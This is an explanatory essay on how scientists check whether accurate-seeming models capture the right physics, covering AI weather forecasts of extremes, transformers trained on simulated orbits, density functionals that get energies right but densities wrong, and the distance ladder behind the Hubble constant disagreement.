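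Raw station data also need cleaning, and this is WeatherReal's main contribution. Jin and colleagues merged records that appeared to come from the same station under different identification numbers, and removed impossible values, such as temperatures beyond the world record. They also compared each station's readings with ERA5 over a year and removed those that were abnormally far from it. This makes the check depend partly on the reanalysis, and a correct but extreme reading that ERA5 had missed could be removed. To limit that risk, they removed a reading only if there was a clear gap between its difference from ERA5 and the station's other differences. Comparing each station with its own past readings would have avoided using ERA5, but would have excluded stations with short records.

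Some newer models are trained directly on station readings, so researchers have to withhold some stations from training to test them. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes one such model and its evaluation on withheld stations. Even this comparison needs a little theory, because a station may be higher or lower than the height used in the model's grid. Air typically cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a station 200 m above the height of its grid cell needs an uncontroversial correction of 1.3 °C.

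### Hiding the strongest storms

Good scores on ordinary days may not carry over to weather more extreme than anything in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet. Because the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, they deleted every moment in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and almost all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes.

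As a control, they made a second training set by deleting a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms. A third set lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, a fourth lacked them only in the North Atlantic, and a fifth was complete. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set, 25 models in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

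The complete and control versions forecast the storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in one day in 2023, but this version predicted that the storm would weaken at first. Yet it was about as accurate as the others on global weather, so anyone who looked only at average scores would have missed the problem.

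The versions of FourCastNet trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low. Those storms get their energy from a different source, and their winds are less closely tied to the central pressure.

### Record-breaking weather

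The weather breaks records every year, so researchers can also test models without hiding any data from them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell on land and each calendar month. In the data for 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and on several days, so these records are not all separate events.

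They compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all days, the AI models mostly made smaller errors. When records were broken, HRES was better at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), especially the short ones. The AI models underpredicted heat records, and the larger the margin over the old record, the more they underpredicted. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang described this as an "implicit ceiling", a limit that the physical equations in HRES don't have.

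Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell leads to what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the old record is 40 °C, and on a certain kind of day 38 °C and 42 °C are equally likely. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 40 °C, which is 2 °C too low on days when the record falls and 2 °C too high on the others. Somebody who scores only the record days will conclude that the forecaster underestimates heat, and will give a perfect mark to anyone who predicts 42 °C every time. AI models of this type learn to minimise average error, so they tend to make forecasts like the 40 °C one.

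Zhang later worked on a study of how much this matters. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted the heat records that four models predicted for 2022:

| Model | Share of actual records missed | Share of predicted records that did not happen | Records predicted for each actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
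| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms, and when they scored only the days with records, it generally came out best. They then tried a score that counts false alarms as well. For a forecast x, an actual temperature y and an old record t, it is

s = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

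where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. With a record of 40 °C, predicting 38 °C when 42 °C occurs costs 4 points, but predicting 42 °C when 38 °C occurs costs −4 + 16 = 12. By this score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

A third method corrects each model's habit of predicting too many or too few extremes, then measures how much information is left. By this method, HRES had no consistent lead, and the models contained roughly the same amount of information about records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that used the same approach, found that the AI models had an advantage in most settings.

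So the ranking depends partly on which mistakes do more harm. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres can tolerate false alarms, and should probably care most about the second column of the table. Somebody deciding whether to evacuate a coast also has to care about the third. Zhang and colleagues were right that the AI models missed more records, but that doesn't show the models can't predict beyond their training data.

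### Forecasts that give probabilities

Forecasters can give the chances of 38 °C and 42 °C instead of choosing between them. They run a model many times with slight variations, and if 10 of 50 runs exceed the record, they put the chance of breaking it at 20%. The usual score for such a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better, and exaggerating the chance raises the average score. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% scores 0.16 on average, while one who says 50% scores 0.25.

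Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that give probabilities to have similar trouble with records, since they are trained on the same data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every run of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction removed part of the physics ensemble's disadvantage, improving its Brier score by 14%.

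This test counts anything above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of the "records" may have been within the range it had seen. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used maxima up to 2021 and tested four AI models. They still beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time, and their advantage on heat grew as the margin over the old record increased. For wind, their advantage shrank when records were broken by wide margins.

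The results for cyclones are also mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. ERA5 also underestimates those winds, so a model trained on it could score well against ERA5 and still give people too little warning.

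### Two versions of the truth

Wessel and colleagues at first scored the forecasts against HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts each forecast. HRES-fc0 and ERA5 both come from ECMWF and use many of the same observations, but they often differ on extremes. In 2022, HRES-fc0 contained 795,818 cases of record heat and ERA5 contained 622,799. Only 317,268 cases were in both, 40% of those in HRES-fc0 and 51% of those in ERA5. Many of the differences were in mountains and along coasts, where HRES-fc0 has finer detail.

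Which model won depended on whether the forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0 or ERA5. The two AI models clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against HRES-fc0, but against ERA5 they were roughly level with it and had worse Brier scores for records three days ahead. An older version of WeatherGen, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, beat the physics ensemble against ERA5 and came last against HRES-fc0. The newer versions were trained further on HRES-fc0. As with Aurora in India, each model looked best against the kind of data it was trained on.

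Wessel and colleagues therefore used thermometer readings from 5,778 stations and defined record temperatures by each station's history. Both AI models again forecast records better than the physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead, while WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. ECMWF had used these stations' readings to make both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, so the readings are not fully independent of the training data. But neither AI model was trained directly on the readings, and the readings don't depend on the physical model that fills in the two gridded datasets.

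The AI forecasts also looked less impressive when checked against stations. Between 50 and 52% of station records were hotter than every AI run, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble. When the AI models were checked against HRES-fc0, no more than 21% of records were hotter than every run. Although part of the increase again comes from comparing a single spot with a grid cell, people experience a heatwave at a single spot.

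This is good evidence about heat in 2022 in places with thermometers. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 also show record heat in different parts of Africa, and it is hard to tell which is right where there are few stations. Training more AI models on either dataset would not resolve the disagreement.

### Accurate forecasts without the butterfly effect

Even perfect forecasts at every station would not show that a model works the way the atmosphere does. Meteorologists think the smallest disturbances in the atmosphere grow fastest. An error in one cloud soon spreads to the clouds around it and eventually to a whole storm, so each improvement in measurement precision adds less forecasting time than the last (the butterfly effect in its strict sense).

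Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested for the butterfly effect by running the same forecast several times with tiny differences in the starting conditions. In physics models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in typical AI models, small differences grew slowly and at the same rate regardless of their size.

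The researchers also trained AI models to run backwards and work out past weather from the present. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy detail, much as stirring coffee destroys any trace of where the milk went in. When they ran the equations of simpler systems backwards, tiny errors grew rapidly. But the AI model stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

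Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a toy atmosphere, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, by training 12 networks of the same design on data with different levels of detail. The networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. The network trained on the full data behaved much more like the equations, with differences that grew rapidly and backward runs that blew up, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

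Pangu-Weather gave a similar result for real weather. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and lacked the effect. The version with 1-hour steps had something like the effect but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, presumably because it had learned more of the fast changes through which errors spread. An AI model trained on coarse data can learn how clouds affect storms on average without simulating the clouds. It then avoids the errors that come with simulating them, so misrepresenting the process seems to improve its forecasts.

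This resembles a model that predicts where a planet will be while using the wrong forces. Sun and colleagues found another example inside tropical cyclones, where the wind V at a distance r from the centre should nearly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. In FourCastNet's forecasts, the balance failed within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even for the version trained on every storm.

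A weather balloon can check that balance in a real storm, at least roughly, but no instrument can check the butterfly effect so directly, because nobody can rerun a day's weather with one small change. The evidence for the effect comes mostly from theory and physics models, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept that an AI model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics model. Everyday forecasts don't help much either, because when the initial differences are larger, forecasts from both kinds of model spread apart in similar ways.

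The missing butterfly effect would matter to an agency deciding whether to pay for better instruments. Suppose that errors in an AI model double every two days, whatever their size. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise would then gain about ten doublings, or 20 more days of useful forecasts. If the butterfly effect is real, the gain would be much smaller. Checking the model's daily forecasts at every station in the world might not warn the agency that the predicted 20-day gain was wrong.

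## Orbits and electron energies that were fitted by the wrong model

Researchers can check whether a model that predicts well has the right physics by testing it on a simulated world whose laws they choose. When one group did this with planets, they found that a neural network could predict positions almost perfectly even though its predictions about gravity made no sense. Quantum chemists have argued since 2017 about a similar fault in some of their formulas, which give good energies for molecules but put the electrons in slightly the wrong places.

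### A network that could predict orbits

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains much else, such as the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned from positions alone, as Kepler did, would learn anything like Newton's law.

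They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. The simulations left out the planets' weak pull on one another. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of bin numbers. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) with 109 million parameters to predict the next numbers in the list.

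A common score for such predictions is R-squared,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On solar systems it had not seen before, the transformer scored above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

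### The inductive bias probe

Every learning method has an inductive bias, which is the way it tends to fill in what its data leave out. Given three points on a slope, for example, one method might continue the slope while another levels off. Vafa and colleagues used the transformer's inductive bias to test what it had learned.

In Newton's theory, a planet's future follows from its state, which consists of the masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. The researchers made up 100 quantities that depended on the state in a simple way, and wrote a dataset of only 100 examples for each. They then fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, which means that they trained each copy a little further, on one of these datasets. Finally, they compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. For any two orbits x and x′, they calculated

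I(x, x′) = − average of [m(x) − m(x′)]²,

where m(x) is one copy's prediction for x and the average runs over all the copies. If the transformer had sorted orbits by their state, I would be close to zero for two orbits in nearly the same state and well below zero for two in very different states. A simple model that received the true state behaved this way. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

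Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. Networks that had learned from lists of moves nearly always chose a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks had recovered only the part of the information about the board that they needed to predict the next move.

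### Five laws of gravity

A more familiar test is whether the transformer can predict force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 more, for which they had given it the true force at only two moments each.

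To find out what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many formulas for one that is short and fits well. The program could combine the two masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas. Here are two of them beside Newton's law:

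| Source of the forces | Force is proportional to | If the distance doubles, the force |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | Falls to a quarter |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | Stays the same |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | May rise, fall or change direction |

As a control, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar examples. The same program found Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the examples nor the program caused the failure.

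The strange formulas shouldn't be taken literally. All five samples came from one set of predictions, so a real law, even an odd one, should have come out much the same each time. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it made up a different law for each sample, but it's more likely that its predictions followed no simple law and the program was fitting noise.

A more serious worry is that the orbits gave the transformer little information about the planets' masses. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier star, although the star pulls harder on the heavy one. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) points out that different physical systems can produce identical observations when a quantity such as mass is hidden. The two known forces in each test system should have helped, since they determine the product of the masses.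 Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions should reveal both masses. The transformer failed this fairer test too. The program's formula this time was m₁e⁻ʳ, which would make gravity 22,000 times weaker, instead of four times weaker, when the distance increases from 10 to 20 units.

Three general-purpose models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when given a planet's positions and ten force values, with no hint that the values were forces. Their training text had surely included Newton's law many times. Newer models may do better.

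### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the bins caused the failure. A network starts training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and has to learn this from the data. Liu's team tried to recover the bins' locations from the internal codes of the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, and got an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered locations, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without a good map of space, the transformer had little chance of calculating distances, let alone forces.

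The bins were also coarse. Each was 100/7,000 ≈ 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where one AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. If somebody draws a straight line through the Earth's last two weekly positions and extends it by another week, the Sun's gravity puts the Earth about

4π² × (7/365)² ≈ 0.015 AU

away from the end of the line. So the effect of gravity on a weekly record of the Earth's orbit was a shift of about one bin, and for more distant planets it was much less.

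Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors grow as a transformer worked from its own earlier predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the transformers much better at recovering from errors. With the right amount of noise, they predicted orbits better than transformers that used bins.

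Whether they also represented forces depended on how many past positions they could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position approximately as

**r**₊ ≈ 2**r**₀ − **r**₋ − (Δt)² GM **r**₀ / |**r**₀|³,

where **r**₋ and **r**₀ are the last two positions and M is the mass of the star. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. If the last two positions were (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), the formula predicts (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Leaving out the last term, which is the effect of the force, would give (1.0199, 0.1987). So a transformer that uses only two positions has to calculate something very like the force to predict well. One that uses a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

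The researchers searched inside the transformers for simple combinations of internal values that tracked the force or the shape of the ellipse. With two positions, they could read off the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the figures were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

The transformers with the longer memory also predicted positions more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Someone choosing between the two kinds of transformer by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses, and testing both on more orbits of the same kind would only reinforce that choice.

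The result is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. All their simulated stars also had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier experiment, star masses varied tenfold, and two positions would not have been enough to determine the force. Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. So a transformer can represent forces if people build in the right assumption, but it is much less clear that one would learn an unknown law without such help.

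Other researchers have had more success extracting laws from networks. A network called *JEPA-Anything* (2026) learned from simulated orbits, and its internal frequencies scaled as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991. Kepler's law gives −1.5. Here too the researchers knew which law to look for. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) is stronger evidence because it tackled a problem with no known formula. It trained a network on simulations of planetary systems, some of which ended in a collision or an ejection, and used symbolic regression to turn the network into equations. The equations also worked for systems with more planets, and over longer times, than those in the training data.

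An ellipse describes an undisturbed orbit well, and its limits would show only if something disturbed the planet. Suppose a push raises the speed of a planet on a circular orbit by 42%, just enough for it to escape. A transformer that calculates forces from the last two positions should soon predict the planet's outward path. One that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would probably keep predicting positions near the old circle for a while. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they trained and tested theirs on undisturbed orbits.

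Both teams could recognise the wrong law because they had programmed the right one. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says he hopes to offer a test bed "where we know what the true world model is". People can use such a test bed to learn that a type of network tends to go wrong, but not to check whether a particular claim about an unknown law is right.

### Right energies from the wrong density

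Density functional theory (DFT), which supplied the A-Lab's list of targets, is the approximate quantum method behind most computed chemistry. Calculating exactly how a molecule's electrons behave becomes impossibly slow as their number grows. DFT instead works with the electron density, which is how thickly the electrons are spread at each point in space. A functional is a rule that turns a whole density into one number, in this case the energy. In theory, an exact functional exists, and its lowest value is the molecule's true energy, which occurs at the true density. Nobody has a usable formula for one part of this functional, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations. For each molecule, a computer adjusts the density until the approximate energy is as low as possible, then outputs both.

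An approximate functional can get the energy right and the density wrong. As a toy example, let a single number x stand for the density, and let the exact energy be (x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 0. Now suppose a chemist uses (x − 1.3)² instead. Its lowest value is also 0, so the energy is perfect, but it puts the density at 1.3. The error in the energy has two parts. At the true density, the approximate energy is too high by 0.3² = 0.09. Moving to the wrong density then lowers it by 0.09, and the total error is

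0.09 − 0.09 = 0.

Fitting functionals only to energies controls the total error but doesn't show whether its two parts are both small or cancel each other. Energies are also a weak guide to the density because the energy curve is flat near its lowest point. In the toy example, a density error of 0.1 changes the energy by only 0.01.

Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) tested for this in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional* by calculating the electron densities of 14 atoms and ions with 128 functionals. The densities had become more accurate over the decades until the early 2000s, and then the trend reversed. The researchers blamed newer functionals with flexible formulas, whose developers had fitted them to energies and given up some physical constraints.

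### Kepp's reply

Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path"*, objected that the reversal was due to nine functionals, almost all from 2011 and 2012 and all from one research group. The test systems were also peculiar. Thirteen of the 14 had only two or four electrons, and ten had a charge between +3 and +8. One was neon stripped of eight of its ten electrons, which ordinary chemistry never produces. Medvedev's team also took its energy errors from general tests on other molecules, so it had not compared densities and energies for the same systems.

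Kepp therefore checked the energies of these ions against experiment. Physicists have measured how much energy it takes to remove each electron from an atom. Taking the two outer electrons from a boron ion with a charge of +1 requires

25.155 + 37.931 ≈ 63.09 electronvolts (eV).

*Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* (Kepp, 2017), a longer version of the reply, gives the errors. M06-2X, a functional that Medvedev and colleagues had ranked very poorly, gave values that were 0.13 eV too low for boron and 0.36 eV too low for the corresponding neon ions. TPSSh, which they had ranked highly, gave values that were 0.27 and 1.19 eV too low. In *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017), Kepp concluded that the density errors did not significantly affect the energies of such ions.

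Kepp was right that 14 unusual systems could not support a claim about DFT in general. But, as Kepp acknowledged, wrong densities can give right energies, so good energies don't rebut a criticism of the densities. One functional, M06, a close relative of M06-2X, gave both poor densities and poor ion energies. Its energies were 0.90 eV too low for boron and 2.87 eV too low for neon, so energies from unfamiliar systems were enough to reveal the problem without checking a different quantity.

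### Newer functionals, with and without machine learning

More recent evidence covers a wider range of substances. Chen, Truhlar and He (2026), in *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals*, compared densities for 145 chemical species. Truhlar helped to develop several of the functionals that did badly, including MN15, so this is not criticism from a rival. The error is the squared difference from a reference density, added up over space and averaged over the species:

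| Functional | Year | Density error (thousandths of an atomic unit) |
|---|---|---|
| PBE0 | 1999 | 1.35 |
| M06-2X | 2008 | 2.33 |
| MN15 | 2016 | 26.05 |
| ωB97M-V | 2016 | 1.35 |
| CF22D | 2023 | 8.07 |
| DCH-D4 | 2026 | 1.19 |

Chen's team made DCH-D4 by refitting MN15's formula to 1,500 reaction energies while also requiring good densities for 98 other molecules. MN15's error is about 19 times that of PBE0, which is 17 years older, so the problem extends beyond highly charged ions. But ωB97M-V also has parameters fitted to energies, and it does as well as PBE0. The newer functionals as a group have not gone wrong, which supports part of Kepp's reply.

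The same paper contains a cleaner experiment, with small neural networks that correct two older functionals, PBE and SCAN. Chen and colleagues trained one version of each network on six energies alone and another on the same energies plus 11 densities. They then tested the energy needed to break each of 103 molecules into atoms, and the densities of 98 molecules:

| Functional | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Density error |
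|---|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE with a network trained on energies | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| PBE with a network trained on energies and densities | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN with a network trained on energies | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| SCAN with a network trained on energies and densities | 3.3 | 0.29 |

Training on energies alone made the densities worse in both cases, and even made SCAN's energies worse on new molecules. Adding densities improved everything. The improvement may be partly due to the amount of data, though, because a density has a value at every point in space and an energy is a single number. The experiment doesn't show how much thousands of extra energies would have helped the networks.

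Microsoft's functional Skala suggests that they might have gained a lot. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained its current version to match about 400,000 accurate energy differences, without using accurate densities as targets. They judged its densities by the dipole moment, which measures how far a molecule's negative charge is displaced from its positive charge. On 151 structures, Skala's error score was 4.43, against 5.18 for the best of the seven other functionals they listed. Its energies and dipole moments improved together in the final stage of training, so improving one probably didn't make the other worse.

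But many different densities have the same dipole moment. The researchers also monitored the dipole moments during training, so these measurements were not entirely held back. Skala's training data contained no crystals, according to *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026), so good densities for molecules may not mean good densities for solids.

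A functional can also do well on both energies and density if it is designed for a narrower range of systems. In *Overfitting by design*, Alaa El-Din and Vinko (2026) trained a network specifically for water, using as few as eight arrangements of atoms, and improved both.

### Reference densities that nobody measured

The reference densities in this dispute came from other calculations. Chen and colleagues used coupled-cluster theory, which needs much more computation and works out how electrons avoid one another without using a density functional. The reference is therefore largely independent of the functionals under test, but it still relies heavily on theory. X-ray maps of electrons also depend on models, and neon ions with a charge of +8 can't be grown into a crystal for X-ray mapping.

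Experiment provides indirect support. Coupled-cluster energies for Kepp's ions, corrected for relativity, agree with the measured energies to about 0.03 eV. Agreement on energies is weak evidence about densities, as the toy example shows, but it is stronger evidence here than it would be for MN15. Nobody adjusted coupled-cluster theory to match a list of energies, so there is less reason to suspect that its errors cancel.

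### Measuring a different kind of quantity

Altering a protein's binding site, or scoring a weather model on record heat, tests predictions of the same quantity under new conditions. The tests of the transformer and the functionals checked a different quantity: the transformer had to predict forces on orbits much like those it had already predicted well, and functionals with good energies were compared on their electron densities. Testing more positions or energies of the familiar kind would mostly have checked what the models already got right.

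People can sometimes calculate a different quantity from predictions they already have. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* that when networks generate paths, small local errors can shift quantities such as the distance travelled or the energy. Suppose a generated path advances one metre at a time but zigzags 10 cm to either side of the true straight line. It is never more than 10 cm off, but each step is √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02 metres long, so the whole path is 2% too long. Checking the length would reveal a consistent error that somebody who looked only at positions might dismiss as noise.

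A quantity stops being an independent check once developers fit to it. DCH-D4 gave good densities partly because it was fitted to them, so Chen and colleagues also tested its predictions of how molecules respond to electric fields, which they had not fitted. Averaged over dipole moments and a related property, DCH-D4's error was 14% smaller than MN15's. Its density error was 22 times smaller than MN15's, which suggests that dipole moments are a fairly insensitive test of the density.

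People can measure dipole moments with fairly little theory. Chemists can fill the gap between two metal plates with a gas and record how much charge the plates hold at a given voltage. Molecules with a dipole moment tend to line up with the electric field, which lets the plates hold more charge, and heating the gas disturbs this alignment. Chemists can then calculate the dipole moment from how the stored charge changes with temperature, without using a density functional.

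If an AI system proposed the formula from sample 2 as a law of gravity, somebody could test it with Cavendish's balance by moving the heavy balls twice as far from the light ones. The formula implies that the twist should stay the same, whereas by Newton's law it should fall to about a quarter. A difference that large would be obvious without an accurate value of G. The metal plates are useful in fewer cases. For example, they couldn't reveal that a functional puts a neon atom's electrons too close to the nucleus or too far from it. The atom has no dipole moment because its electrons are spread evenly around the nucleus, and the functional would still correctly predict zero.

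## The distant universe and the deep past

A physicist who doubts a law of gravity can move the lead balls in Cavendish's balance and measure again. Astronomers and geologists can't move a galaxy or make the Earth form again. They have plenty of readings that need little theory, but getting from those readings to the age of a rock or the expansion rate of the universe takes a long chain of further assumptions.

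Astronomers record four things about a distant object fairly directly: its position in the sky, its brightness, its spectrum (how much light it gives off at each wavelength), and the time at which its light or gravitational waves arrive. Software, some of it now based on machine learning, cleans these records, but people with rival theories of the universe rarely disagree about them. Astronomers have to infer the object's distance.

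### The distance ladder

The Hubble constant, H₀, is the speed at which distant galaxies recede divided by their distance. Its unit is kilometres per second per megaparsec (Mpc), and a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years. Speed is easier to measure than distance. Each chemical element absorbs light at particular wavelengths, which physicists measure in laboratories, and astronomers find a galaxy's speed by measuring how much these wavelengths have stretched in its spectrum. They measure distances with a series of methods called the distance ladder, in which each method calibrates the next.

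The distance ladder starts with geometry. As the Earth circles the Sun, a nearby star appears to shift against the background. Half the full shift is the star's parallax, and a star with a parallax of p arcseconds is 1/p parsecs away. This method needs little more than trigonometry and the size of the Earth's orbit, but the angles are tiny. A star 2,000 parsecs away has a parallax of 0.0005 arcseconds. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that parallaxes from the Gaia satellite still had an offset of about 14 millionths of an arcsecond after the official correction. The uncertainty in that offset alone corresponds to a 0.9% uncertainty in distance.

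Geometry also gives the distances to a few objects much further away. In the galaxy NGC 4258, clouds of water vapour orbit a black hole and emit strong radio signals. The signals' Doppler shift gives a cloud's speed v, and the slow drift of that shift gives its acceleration a. For a circular orbit, the radius is r = v²/a. If the radius covers an angle θ in the sky, the distance is r/θ, which comes to 7.58 Mpc with an error of 1.5%. Besides geometry, this measurement relies on the mechanics of orbits and a model of how the disc of clouds is tilted and warped.

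The second rung usually consists of Cepheids, bright stars that swell and shrink over days or weeks. Slower ones are more luminous, so the period shows how luminous a Cepheid is, once astronomers have calibrated the relation on Cepheids at known distances. They express brightness in magnitudes, where lower numbers are brighter and five magnitudes are a factor of 100. If a star appears at magnitude m, and would appear at magnitude M from 10 parsecs away, its distance D in megaparsecs follows from

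m − M = 5 log₁₀ D + 25.

This rung adds the assumption that Cepheids in other galaxies follow the same relation, after corrections for dust, chemical composition and light from neighbouring stars.

Cepheids are too faint to see in most galaxies, so the third rung uses Type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarf stars. Radioactive nickel-56 provides most of their light. Those that fade slowly are more luminous, and after corrections for this and for colour, the distance to a single supernova is good to about 6%. Chen and Wang describe a ladder that calibrates 42 of these supernovae with Cepheids in the same galaxies, finds M ≈ −19.25, and applies that value to 277 more distant ones. If one of those appears at magnitude 16.6, then

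D = 10^((16.6 + 19.25 − 25)/5) ≈ 148 Mpc.

If its galaxy recedes at 10,800 km/s, H₀ is about 73, ignoring a correction of a few per cent for changes in the expansion rate.

This last rung assumes that near and distant supernovae are alike, which is open to dispute. In 2025 a South Korean team argued that a supernova's luminosity depends on the age of the star that exploded, and that the universe's expansion may be slowing down instead of speeding up. According to the Greek news site Enikos, a team led by Phil Wiseman replied that the study had treated a galaxy's age as the age of the exploded star.

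### A disagreement about the Hubble constant

Cosmologists can also get H₀, today's expansion rate, from the cosmic microwave background, light that dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. They measure the typical angular size of its warm and cool patches and calculate the patches' actual size from the physics of hot gas. They then use the standard model of cosmology, called ΛCDM, to work out how the universe has expanded since. The resulting value of H₀ is a prediction that depends on ΛCDM being right.

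The prediction is 67.24 ± 0.35. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, combined the main local methods, with help from competing teams, and got 73.50 ± 0.81. The gap, measured in combined errors, is

(73.50 − 67.24) / √(0.81² + 0.35²) ≈ 7.1,

which is far too large to be chance if the stated errors are right.

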